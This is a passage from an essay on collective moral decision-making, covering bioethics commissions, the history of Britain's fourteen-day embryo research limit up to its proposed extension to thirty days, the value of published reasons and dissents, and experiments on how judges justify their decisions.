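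Beauchamp's reply weakens Toulmin's observation but does not refute it. A Catholic and a humanist can both accept "respect for persons" and still disagree about why persons deserve respect. The commissioners managed without a shared theory, and Beauchamp does not claim that they had one. But neither Toulmin's account nor Beauchamp's reply shows that their recommendations were correct.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same habit throughout the law. He calls it an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, but leave the general theory open. For example, people may support a law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine.

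Sunstein's most detailed case is the U.S. Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in sentences to the amount of crime. The commissioners gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences judges had imposed in the past, departing from them only for specific reasons.

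This approach helps people who must decide many cases and go on working together. Judges save time and don't have to attack each other's deepest beliefs. The losing side, in Sunstein's words, will "lose a decision, but not the world," because nobody has declared its whole outlook mistaken. But Sunstein grants that such agreements may be unjust. If past judges were ignorant or prejudiced, a commission that adopts their average sentence also adopts some of their prejudice, and it has set aside the theories that might have exposed the problem.

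People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about cases. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people still argue about abortion. Agreement on principles alone is much less useful to a minister, as Norway's list of values showed. A commission's agreement is most useful when it covers the particular question the minister asked, even if the members have different reasons for their answer.

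### When the reasons and the result come apart

Members' different reasons cause trouble when a group has to publish a single argument. Sunstein mentions in a note that groups with such differences face problems of collective choice, but he does not discuss them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed one such problem, the doctrinal paradox, in *The One and the Many* (1993).

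In an invented case, three judges must decide whether a hospital may stop feeding an unconscious woman through a tube. The law in this case allows it only if tube feeding counts as medical treatment and the woman would have refused such treatment.

| | Is tube feeding medical treatment? | Would she have refused treatment? | May the feeding stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
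| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each judge is consistent. But a majority accepts each of the two premises, which together imply that the feeding may be stopped, and a majority also says that it may not be stopped. The feeding therefore continues if the judges vote on the result and stops if they vote on each premise and then draw the conclusion, even though the choice of procedure has nothing to do with the woman.

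Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that gives all members equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into a consistent group judgment. A group has to relax one of those demands, for instance by letting its votes on the premises override its vote on the conclusion.

Under the jury theorem's assumptions, that choice affects how often the judges make each kind of mistake. Suppose that each judge is right about each premise with probability 0.6, independently of the other judges and of the other premise. If the law allows the feeding to stop, voting on the premises gives that result about 42% of the time and voting on the conclusion about 30%. If one premise is false, so that the feeding should continue, voting on the premises wrongly stops it about 23% of the time and voting on the conclusion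 about 15%. Voting on the premises is therefore more likely to end the feeding whether or not it should end. Which procedure is better depends on whether it is worse to stop the feeding wrongly or to continue it wrongly, which is another normative question.

A commission can run into the same problem without noticing. If its members approve a report chapter by chapter and then vote on the recommendation, they may recommend the opposite of what their published argument implies, even though a majority supported each step of it.

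### Who picked the people who agreed

Critics of bioethics commissions say that a commission can reach consensus simply because its appointer chose like-minded people. Benjamin's example, the Appleton Consensus, is open to this criticism. In 1988, thirty-three physicians, bioethicists and medical economists from ten countries met in Appleton, Wisconsin, and endorsed guidelines for stopping medical treatment, with dissent on only two matters of detail. Benjamin asks whether people from these professions could have given the views of nurses and patients the same weight as their own.

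The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt went further in a 2002 essay, calling consensus formation "the creation of an ideology". In the encyclopedia entry *Consensus, Role and Authority of*, Moreno describes the underlying worry that bioethicists' differences are often ideological, which would make their pronouncements as suspect as any partisan's. Moreno also accepts that bioethicists tend to prize individual self-determination, a priority many cultures do not share.

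The cloning vote shows how much appointments can matter. If President Bush had replaced two of the ten members who backed the moratorium with people who favoured the research, the recommendation would have gone the other way by nine votes to eight. A differently chosen council would almost certainly have reached the same verdict on cloning children, because members who disagreed deeply about embryos had agreed on it, as had Congress and most of the public. A government could test whether other agreements depend on appointments by having someone else appoint a second commission and comparing the results. This wouldn't require knowing the right answer, although both commissions could still make the same mistake.

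Benjamin's own defence of consensus is modest. He argues that if a group has a broad membership, gives every reasonable position a fair hearing and lets no faction dominate, its uncoerced agreement puts the burden of argument on those who disagree, though they may still be right. Moreno similarly thinks that a group should worry more about whether its proceedings were fair and accurate than about whether it has found an objectively right answer.

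Walker and Lovat make a bolder claim for what they call dialogic consensus. They agree with the critics that neither a vote nor "ethics-by-committee" has moral authority. In their view, authority comes from free argument among the people the decision will affect. All of them take part, anyone may question any claim, somebody explains the technical terms, and nobody applies pressure. These conditions come largely from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Everyone must find the outcome acceptable, but it need not be anyone's favourite, so dialogic consensus would include some of what Benjamin calls compromise. Walker and Lovat claim only that such a group will probably find the best decision for those people in that situation.

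This is a good answer to the charge of hand-picking when a patient, her family and her doctors can all take part, because nobody has appointed them. It works less well when one of them refuses to discuss the decision. Walker and Lovat consider parents who refuse chemotherapy for a child with an aggressive tumour because they believe they must not interfere with the will of God. They think it arguable that parents who reject all rational discussion have excluded themselves, and that the state may then decide in their place. There may be excellent reasons to treat the child anyway, but the remaining participants agree partly because the people who disagreed are no longer taking part, which is very close to the hand-picking that critics complained about.

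A national policy on embryo research also affects too many people for all of them to meet and discuss it. Walker and Lovat allow representatives to take part instead, and hold that a consensus among the representatives would bind their community. Whoever chooses the representatives will have much the same influence over the result as Bush had over his council.

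## The fourteen-day limit on embryo research, 1984 to 2026

British law lets scientists keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Mary Warnock's committee proposed this limit, one of Benjamin's examples of compromise, in 1984, and Parliament enacted it in 1990. It has lasted far longer than most commission advice. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended raising the limit to thirty days.

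The government set up the committee in 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Its sixteen members included doctors, a lawyer, a theologian and the biologist Anne McLaren. Warnock thought it helped to have a philosopher as chair. She said in BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule* that opponents of the research would not have trusted a committee led by a doctor or a scientist, whom they suspected of having no regard for morality.

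Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, used newly released government files to reconstruct the committee's work. By November 1983 the committee, ministers and MPs had received eight letters in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 that objected specifically to experiments on embryos. Letters are a poor sample of public opinion. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, pointed out that people with the firmest views tend to be the loudest, and that most of the public was more confused and more open-minded.

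Some committee members weighed the loss of embryos against the benefits of the research, such as better infertility treatment and fewer genetic diseases. Others felt that the research was wrong however much good it did. The limit Warnock ended up defending was apparently a compromise even for her. In October 1983 the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, noted that Warnock could find no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but that she recognised public feeling probably required a cut-off point.

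Many members and witnesses began by asking when life begins, but Warnock thought the answer would settle nothing, because eggs and sperm are also alive and human. She didn't think it helped to ask whether an embryo is a person either, because calling something a person is already a decision about how to treat it. A list of features therefore cannot determine who is a person, as it can determine whether a bird is a yellow wagtail or a grey one. The committee therefore asked how people ought to treat an embryo, a normative question that further discoveries in embryology could not answer.

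### Choosing the day

On 9 November 1983, fifteen of the sixteen members spent the whole day in London discussing embryo research. Their briefing papers listed possible cut-off points at five or six days, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb, at eleven or twelve days, when implantation ends, and at fourteen days. The papers also warned that these points were somewhat arbitrary, and that a technological breakthrough could overturn the reasons for them.

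An argument from embryology, which McLaren was good at explaining, persuaded most members. A fertilised egg divides into a ball of cells, most of which form the placenta and membranes. The fetus develops from a small disc inside the ball. At about fourteen days a line called the primitive streak starts to form on this disc. One streak normally means one fetus, two can mean identical twins, and sometimes no streak forms. Until the streak forms, as Croft recalled in 2008, nobody can tell whether there will be one individual, two or none.

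At the November meeting, the members agreed on the landmarks but not on a number of days. According to the minutes, they chose a fourteen-day limit in December, after some members said that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. They also agreed to mention the primitive streak.

The primitive streak gives a reason to say that no definite individual exists for the first two weeks, but it doesn't follow that scientists may destroy what does exist. Someone could reply that cells that might become two people deserve at least as much protection as cells that can become only one. Croft found the justification "a bit tortuous", because "there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special."

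Warnock argued that the law needed a number of days, though she never claimed that an embryo changes completely overnight. If Parliament had defined the crime by a stage of development, another scientist could have proposed a more important stage, or a defendant could have said that this particular embryo was slow to develop. A count of days is much harder to dispute. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". She freely admitted that the number was arbitrary, though not in the sense that the committee had chosen it at random.

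The need for a clear number is a good defence of fourteen days against thirteen or fifteen, either of which would have served. Drivers need a speed limit for the same reason, and nobody has to prove that thirty miles an hour is safe and thirty-one is dangerous. But this need doesn't help anyone choose between fourteen days and a complete ban, or between fourteen days and forty, because forty is just as clear a number.

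### Nine members against seven

The committee published three dissents with its report. Two members wanted surrogacy to remain available, under controls, as a last resort. Three members opposed all experiments on embryos. Another four accepted research on embryos left over from infertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. The committee therefore supported some embryo research by thirteen to three, but supported creating embryos for it by only nine to seven.

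Warnock wrote afterwards that the committee had to choose between controlled research and none, with no halfway position. But the four members had found one, which was to permit research only on spare embryos. Its weakness is that a spare embryo and a purpose-made one are the same kind of thing, and the research destroys both. The four could answer that nobody made the spare embryo in order to destroy it, and that it was probably going to die anyway. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, one speaker in the Commons debate of November 1984 accused people who held this position of "not facing the realities", because spare embryos were becoming scarce as clinics froze more of them. That may have been true, but scarcity has no bearing on whether the moral distinction is sound.

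Warnock thought the committee was right not to give ministers the unanimous answer they may have hoped for, because the country was divided and a unanimous committee would not have represented it.

### Critics on both sides

Robert Edwards, a pioneer of IVF, defended embryo research on utilitarian grounds. He argued that early embryos feel no pain, while infertile couples and families with genetic diseases suffer a great deal, so the balance is entirely in favour of research. But if only pain matters, fourteen days is much too strict. An embryo of that age has no nerve cells, so the limit should come many weeks later, when it might begin to feel something.

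Warnock accepted part of this. The committee allowed research partly because of its benefits. But she denied that pain was the only harm to consider, since destroying an embryo is surely a harm to it if anything is. She also asked what would stop a scientist from keeping embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she thought no one would find morally tolerable. A consistent utilitarian might well tolerate it, so the example persuades only people who already share her reaction. She openly called the choice of fourteen days "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive", and perhaps sentimental, and held that morality cannot do without sentiment.

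Relying on sentiment forced the committee to decide whose sentiments counted. If strong feeling is a reason for a limit, the 284 letters against experiments were also a reason for a ban. The committee judged that the benefits of research outweighed those feelings before the fourteenth day but not after it, and Warnock did not explain how anyone could check that judgement.

Opponents of all embryo research argued that an embryo is potentially a person and should be protected as one. Warnock replied that an egg is also a potential person, given the right conditions, and that nobody has a duty to supply those conditions every time. She added that many embryos die naturally, often without anyone noticing. An opponent can answer that an egg on its own is not yet a new organism, and that natural deaths do not excuse deliberate ones. The opponents' best point was that researchers deliberately create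 embryos and then destroy them. Warnock said that the motive, to improve human life, was good, but conceded that the two sides had reached "a point of no reconciliation".

Peter Singer and Deane Wells complained in 1984 that government ethics committees were bound to reach wishy-washy conclusions, and wanted experts to replace them. Warnock denied that there were moral experts and hoped only for a law that people would consent to "whatever their mental reservations".

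### Six years in Parliament

The government did not take sides immediately. When the Lords debated the proposals on 31 October 1984, the minister said that the committee's own members had disagreed about research and surrogacy, and promised public consultation until the end of the year (Hansard, 1984). In November an MP presented a petition from 2,962 constituents asking Parliament to forbid all embryo research except research solely for the benefit of the embryo concerned (Hansard, *Human Embryos*, 1984).

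For a while the petitioners seemed likely to win. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell to ban the research. Powell's opponents delayed the bill until it ran out of time. Doctors and scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body to show that they could control the work. Critics meanwhile attacked the distinction between the "pre-embryo" of the first two weeks and the "embryo proper", which they saw as a convenient invention. Warnock and McLaren spent most of these years lobbying for legislation.

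In April 1990 the Commons supported embryo research by 364 to 193. Nobody had discovered anything new about the moral status of embryos since 1985. Many more MPs voted than in 1985, and supporters of the research had spent five years talking about children with genetic diseases. Days before the vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid such diseases. MPs who changed their minds may have had a good reason, since the benefits had become more certain, but that could persuade only people who already thought benefits were relevant.

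The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day at the latest. After that day, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the streak has appeared. Researchers also need a licence from a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). On creating embryos for research, Parliament followed the committee's majority of nine rather than its minority of seven.

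### From fourteen days to thirty

For its first 25 years, the limit stopped very little research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for that long. This changed in 2016, when two papers raised the possibility of growing embryos beyond fourteen days (Nuffield Foundation, *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes a collection of views on legal limit*). In 2024 the HFEA recommended changing the law to extend the limit to 28 days, arguing that longer experiments could improve the understanding of miscarriage, genetic conditions and early human development (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). An international group of experts later proposed a "roadmap" to the same limit.

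The Nuffield Council began its review in early 2025 with a grant from Wellcome, a foundation that also funds developmental biology. It gathered evidence and held public dialogues, including a summit, announced in *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2026), where about 110 people from across the country learned about the rule and discussed it. A working group of specialists then weighed the options, and the Council recommended thirty days. Its recommendation differed from the HFEA's by two days, which matters very little.

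The change from fourteen to thirty days matters, and new laboratory techniques alone don't justify it. The primitive streak still appears when it did in 1984, and a definite individual still exists only afterwards. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, made a similar point when the review began. The Council quoted her as saying that the fundamental ethical considerations "may be largely unchanged" since the Act, although advances in science and changing social norms could affect how people weigh them.

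A supporter of the extension can explain consistently why the answer should change. On this view, an embryo's moral importance grows gradually, and research is permissible when its benefits outweigh that importance. In 1984 there was nothing to gain from permitting experiments on the twentieth day, because nobody could do them. Now there may be a lot to gain, so the same principle supports a later limit. But this argument treats the primitive streak as only one consideration among several, so it gives anyone who thinks embryos become off limits when the streak appears no reason to move the limit.

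Supporters expect fairly specific benefits from an extension. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body recommending extension of*, says that little is known about the period between fourteen and thirty days, when organs such as the heart begin to form. Norah Fogarty of King's College London argues that to prevent congenital conditions and miscarriages, researchers have to study the stages at which they arise. She regards the limit as an ethical question for society rather than for scientists, and cites surveys that show public support for embryo research. She also considers 110 people a normal size for a gathering like the Council's, which deliberately included people from minorities and people with experience of the treatments involved.

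Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, argues that scientists told the public about the benefits that moved it, and that the same scientists stand to gain most directly from an extension. Earlier promises that embryonic stem cells would cure all manner of diseases now seem exaggerated to her, and she considers the new ones "profoundly speculative". She also doubts that the fourteen-day rule was ever a moral constraint, because it forbade something nobody could yet do, and scientists asked for a later limit once they could do it.

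At least one supporter of the research said much the same long before. *The Warnock Debate*, a hostile account of a public debate, reports a gynaecologist admitting that the limit's "real criterion" was how long researchers could keep embryos alive, and that the limit was only for the present. The committee's papers suggest otherwise. Its staff had warned members against relying on what was technically possible, because the technology would improve, and the members looked for a biological reason that would still hold when it did. Smajdor is right that the rule hardly restricted scientists for decades, but that doesn't mean the committee chose it for that reason.

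Her complaint about the promises is harder to answer. Scientists are the obvious people to ask what an experiment might reveal, and having an interest in the answer doesn't make them wrong. But a member of the public who spends a few days on the subject can't easily tell a likely treatment from one that scientists merely hope for. Unlike moral claims, these promises can be checked against what happened later. The Council could have given the participants a list of what scientists promised in the 1980s and 1990s and what came of each promise. It would have shown that the promise of testing embryos for genetic disease had turned out well, and the promise of cures from embryonic stem cells much less well.

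Hamm has also warned that Britain risks "falling behind" other countries in fertility research (BioNews, *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*). That risk may matter to a minister, but it would exist even if the research were morally wrong.

### The test of time

The legal scholar Emma Cave writes that the Warnock report has "stood the test of time", but the two parts of its fourteen-day limit have faced very different tests. The permission to do research before the fourteenth day survived organised opposition from the beginning. Regulators went on to allow research on stem cells, cloned embryos and embryos that combine human and animal material, without the political deadlock seen in Germany and the United States. The ban on research after the fourteenth day had no serious opponents until scientists wanted to study embryos for longer, and eight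 years after the 2016 papers, the regulator recommended replacing it.

Franklin sees the willingness to revise the limit as a strength. She argues that critics who call it arbitrary miss the point, because laws must be changeable to last, and people can agree on a new limit as they agreed on the old one. Her argument explains very well how a country can keep a workable law while its citizens disagree about embryos. It also means that a law with a different limit might have lasted just as well.

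The German case makes it especially hard to treat a law's survival as evidence that it is morally right. In December 1990, a month after the British Act received royal assent, Germany adopted a law that forbids destructive research on embryos from fertilisation onwards, and it too has lasted for decades. Unless the right answer depends on the country, at least one of these laws is wrong about what scientists may do to an embryo in its first two weeks. Franklin adds that public support for the principle behind the German law has been shrinking, while successive British governments have had enough public confidence to revise theirs. That difference can help a minister choose a rule that people will accept, but it leaves a minister who wants to know whether an embryo matters morally on the tenth day no better placed than the committee was in 1983.

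## Published reasons: what a written justification commits a body to

The written reasons that a body publishes with its decision can matter decades later and in cases the body never considered. Warnock's committee recommended a fourteen-day limit on embryo research and gave a reason for it, the appearance of the primitive streak. Because the committee gave that reason, people who want a thirty-day limit have to explain why the reason should no longer settle the matter.

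In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is more general than the result it supports, so people who give one commit themselves, at least provisionally, to the other results it supports. If I tell a friend to skip a film because it is three hours long, my reason covers every three-hour film, including the ones I love. I can still recommend a long film, but I have to say what makes it different or admit that length was not my whole reason. I would not have to explain this if I had only said "don't go".

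On Schauer's account, this is also why many legal decisions come without reasons. A jury announces only its verdict, and a trial judge who sustains an objection usually doesn't explain why. Juries and judges have one matter to decide, often quickly, and a general statement would commit them to results they have not thought about.

### The second patient

Suppose a hospital ethics committee considers the case of an eighty-year-old man on dialysis who is dying of cancer and has a few weeks to live. The sessions leave him exhausted and in pain, and he has asked to stop. The committee agrees, "because the burden outweighs the benefit".

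A month later the same committee considers a woman of thirty with a severe intellectual disability. Dialysis could keep her alive for years, but she doesn't understand it, and nurses have to hold her down while she screams. Her guardian says the burden is dreadful and asks the committee to apply the reason it has already given. Most members feel strongly that she should live.

They could follow the reason and let her die. They could fairly reply that years of life are a greater benefit than weeks, but then they have to say roughly how much distress a year of life is worth, and the next guardian will use their answer. Or they could point out that the man had asked to stop, and change the reason to "because the patient judges that the burden outweighs the benefit". That version gives no guidance about patients who cannot judge, including this one, and it would also let a young man refuse dialysis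 that he tolerates well. If none of these options satisfies them, they may have to reconsider their decision about the first patient.

In 1977, Massachusetts's highest court faced a similar difficulty in the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a sixty-seven-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. A trial judge had allowed doctors to withhold chemotherapy, partly because of the quality of life Saikewicz could expect even if the treatment worked. The high court accepted the result but saw that this reason might justify other decisions if people took it to mean that a disabled person's life is worth less. It firmly rejected that meaning and read "quality of life" as referring to the pain and disorientation that chemotherapy would cause him.

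The more definite a reason is, the more it commits the body that gives it. "The burden outweighs the benefit" provides no way to measure either one, so a committee can nearly always claim in a later case that the weights were different. One way to test such a reason is to ask the committee's members to describe a patient for whom it would require the opposite decision. If they can't, they have committed themselves to very little.

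### What reasons can do when nobody knows the answer

Published reasons constrain their authors, let other people find errors, and show respect to the people who lost. The constraint requires only consistency, so it does not depend on knowing the right answer, but a committee that undervalued disabled people's lives in every case would also satisfy it.

Outsiders can still find some errors. A doctor can check the man's prognosis, and a philosopher can check whether the conclusion follows or think of a case that makes the reason look absurd. But outsiders will probably miss a mistaken value that they share with the committee.

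Giving reasons can also show respect, even when nobody knows the right answer. Schauer contrasted giving reasons with relying on authority, as a parent does by saying "because I said so". A court has governance authority and could demand obedience without explanation, so when it explains itself, it treats the losing side as people who can assess an argument. The explanation shows respect only if it is sincere. A guardian who discovered that the committee had really been trying to save money would be more insulted by its published reasons than if it had given none.

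Reasons can also make people more willing to obey. *Giving Reasons as a Means to Enhance Compliance with Legal Norms* (2022) reports experiments in which people were more inclined to comply with a legal norm after reading good reasons for it, while questionable reasons could make them less inclined. Publishing reasons therefore helps honest bodies with good arguments, but presumably also helps a body whose readers mistake its bad argument for a good one.

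### Reasons written after the fact

The main objection to relying on published reasons is that they may have had nothing to do with the decision. American Legal Realists argued early in the twentieth century that judges decide first, largely by their sense of what is fair, and look for legal reasons afterwards.

Experiments provide good evidence that this can happen. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 U.S. federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The share of judges who upheld the lower court's judgment differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed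 the precedent and various policy considerations but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges under similar influences used various legal techniques to justify the biased result.

The researchers found the problem only by comparing American judges who had received different defendants. Each judge's opinion gave respectable legal grounds, so nobody could have found the problem by reading a single one. An AI system's stated reasoning may likewise not match the process that produced its answer.

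Defenders of published reasons can reply that a rationalisation still binds its author in later cases. In a 2004 experiment by Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley, people chose between a man and a woman for a job in construction. One candidate had more education and the other more experience. People tended to choose the man either way, and to cite whichever qualification he had more of. But someone who says that education matters most has given a reason to hire a woman the next time she is the better educated candidate. Even an insincere reason can be used this way, as long as someone remembers it and a similar case comes up. The reply therefore works better for a court or a hospital committee, which decides case after case, than for a commission that publishes one report and disbands.

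Even courts may be less bound than this suggests. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which 299 judges from seven countries chose a prison sentence in an international criminal appeal. The experiment barely detected any effect of a precedent, and the estimated effect was smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Richard Posner, then newly retired as a federal appeals judge, said in 2017 that Supreme Court precedents were often "extremely easy to get around" (quoted in *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*). Judges usually get around a precedent by distinguishing it, which means pointing to a difference between the earlier case and the new one. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, notes that a devious judge could cite a difference without really thinking it matters.

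These findings weaken the reply but don't defeat it. Judges in experiments don't have to persuade colleagues, worry about a higher court or face the next litigant. A judge who distinguishes a precedent also has to publish another reason, which lawyers can quote in the next case. Published reasons constrain judges only to the extent that other people are willing to enforce them.

### Experiments with working judges

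Writing out reasons before deciding might change the decision. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't justify in writing a result that had seemed right. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested this on 145 working judges from Zhejiang province in China.

In the story the judges read, three men robbed a woman and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car and hit them, and one later died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter, and choose a sentence. Some judges also read that the woman was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which would be dealt with in a separate trial. The bribe should have made no difference. Liu had some judges decide straight away, some write their reasons first, and some wait a minute before deciding.

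| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons apparently removed most of the bias, but so did pausing for a minute, which suggests that the benefit came from thinking for longer. The judges who wrote reasons were also less confident in their decisions (64% against 72%). In a second case, about a thief who had recently left prison for an earlier theft, the law did call for a longer sentence. There the extra information added about a year under all three procedures, so writing reasons didn't just make judges ignore what they had read.

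The groups were small, with about two dozen judges in each, and the reduction in bias from writing reasons was only marginally significant. *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2018) found a much smaller effect in Sweden. In that study, 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges said how far a witness's old conviction for arms trafficking damaged his credibility, and some first had to give reasons on both sides. Among the professionals, 79% of those who gave reasons said the conviction was irrelevant, against 76% of the others. Among the lay judges, the figures were 61% and 63%. Few of the professionals seemed biased to begin with, so the exercise had little to correct.

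Whether judges write their reasons before or after deciding may matter a good deal. In an earlier experiment by Liu, judges decided a case in which a poor man had injured somebody while taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. The law required him to pay full compensation. Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 ordered full payment, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave a verdict first and justified it afterwards. A further group of about fifty judges were told that outsiders would see their decisions. This made no detectable difference, though a study this small could easily have missed one.

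Who writes the reasons also seems to matter. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that judges' biases grew stronger when they delegated the writing of reasons, as many do to their clerks. Commissions also rely heavily on staff to draft their reports, so if the result holds for them, members would do better to write down their own reasons before they see a draft.

It is harder to say what counts as bias on a moral question. Liu could call the bribe irrelevant because it is legally irrelevant, but no law settles whether a commissioner's revulsion at experiments on embryos is a bias to remove or one of the sentiments that Warnock thought morality needs. Liu mentions research in which deliberation made people worse at aesthetic judgements, but sets it aside on the grounds that judging legal cases is mostly analytical. Moral judgement might be less analytical. An experiment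 could show that writing reasons weakens commissioners' revulsion without showing that this improves their advice.

### Orders without reasons

The U.S. Supreme Court usually explains its decisions at length, but it often gives no reasons for its emergency orders. These are rulings on urgent requests, typically to suspend a lower court's order while a lawsuit continues. In its *Order List* (2026) for 2 November, the Court refused a request from the federal government in a single sentence. On 3 December it turned down another application, and two justices noted that they would have granted it for one of the applicants, James Childs, but did not say what set him apart.

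Such orders have become much more important. ProPublica counted 63 substantive ones in the term that ended in October 2025, compared with 56 signed decisions in argued cases, and found that only 17% of the votes on such orders left any public record. But the court gave some rationale in 14 of the 21 emergency cases in which it had sided, at least partly, with the Trump administration by early October 2025, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court expands its ‘emergency’ docket* (2025).

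One of the unexplained orders soon caused confusion. In June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended a ruling by a federal judge, Brian Murphy, that the government could not deport migrants to countries other than their own without first giving them a chance to object. Murphy concluded that his separate order protecting eight men bound for South Sudan still applied. Ten days after the suspension, the justices had to explain that it did not, and the government deported the men. A sentence or two of reasons in June might have prevented the misunderstanding.

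By contrast, a short explanation was quite useful in a dispute about the president's power to dismiss officials. In May 2025 the court let President Trump remove members of two independent agencies while their lawsuits continued, because those agencies probably exercised considerable executive power. The justices added that the Federal Reserve was different, evidently because they saw that their reason might be applied to it too. When a judge later reinstated dismissed members of a third agency, the court ruled that the earlier case settled the matter. It wrote that interim orders do not finally decide the law, but they "inform" what judges should do "in like cases" (quoted in NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge*). A judge needs to know the reason for the first decision to tell which cases are like it.

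The Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* (2026) describes a disagreement among Supreme Court justices about how much to explain their emergency rulings. Elena Kagan said in 2025 that the court should explain them. Amy Coney Barrett responded to such criticism in a speech the same year. She stressed that the orders are temporary and said that a full opinion "risks a lock-in effect" when the case returns for a proper hearing. Neil Gorsuch rebuked a trial judge for failing to follow an earlier emergency ruling, and wrote that the reasoning in such rulings binds lower courts.

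Barrett has a good reason for caution, and it would justify silence if the orders affected only the parties. But it is hard to reconcile with Gorsuch's position, because judges cannot follow reasoning that nobody has written down. Silence also makes the charge of favouritism difficult to answer. By one count that the Congressional Research Service cites, the administration had won 20 of 25 emergency decisions by late December 2025. It may have won so often because it chose strong cases to bring, or because a majority of justices favour its policies, and outsiders cannot tell which from an order without reasons. A bill in Congress, the Shadow Docket Sunlight Act of 2025, would require the court to publish its reasons and each justice's vote for many of these orders.

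### Reasons given too early

Schauer later worried about something very similar to Barrett's lock-in effect, even in ordinary cases. Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers* sets out the argument of Schauer's 2006 article, *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* A judge has one dispute vividly in view and wants a result that is fair to the people in it. The judge is therefore likely to treat the case as more typical than it is, and to announce a reason that works badly for the many cases that have not yet come to court.

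Later courts may then feel obliged to follow the bad rule, or may extend it by analogy. The rule can also go unchallenged, because once it is clear who would win, the other side has little reason to pay for a trial. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and change a good rule because of one bad result. A rule that gives the right result 99 times in 100 is probably a good one, but the hundredth case is the most likely to reach a court.

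Sherwin accepts most of this but thinks traditional habits of judging provide some protection, because judges who read earlier decisions and compare their facts are at least thinking about more than one dispute. Both scholars recommend deciding on narrow grounds and waiting for more cases before stating a general rule.

The dialysis committee could have done this by writing that the man could stop dialysis because he had asked to, was going to die within weeks and found the sessions painful, without saying whether any one of those facts would have been enough. It would then have been free to think properly about the woman's case when it arrived, but her guardian would have had much less to hold the committee to.

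## Dissent: what recording disagreement achieves

Suppose the members of the dialysis committee had disagreed about the dying man. One member thinks he is depressed and might want to live a little longer if a doctor treated the depression. If the committee publishes her explanation of why its decision is wrong, that explanation is a dissent. A colleague agrees that the man may stop dialysis, but only because the patient asked to, and thinks the committee should not have weighed burdens against benefits. His published statement is a concurrence, because he accepts the committee's result but rejects its reasons. The committee could also announce only that it approved the request by seven votes to one, without saying who disagreed or why.

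*Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts* (Kelemen, 2013) describes two German courts that have published disagreement without naming the dissenters. The Federal Constitutional Court once revealed that it had voted twenty to two in a case about European defence treaties, to stop rumours of a close vote. Bavaria's constitutional court has published dissents since 1948 but leaves out the judge's name. An unsigned dissent gives readers the whole argument and protects its author, but nobody can hold the author to it in a later case.

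### Publishing dissents or speaking with one voice

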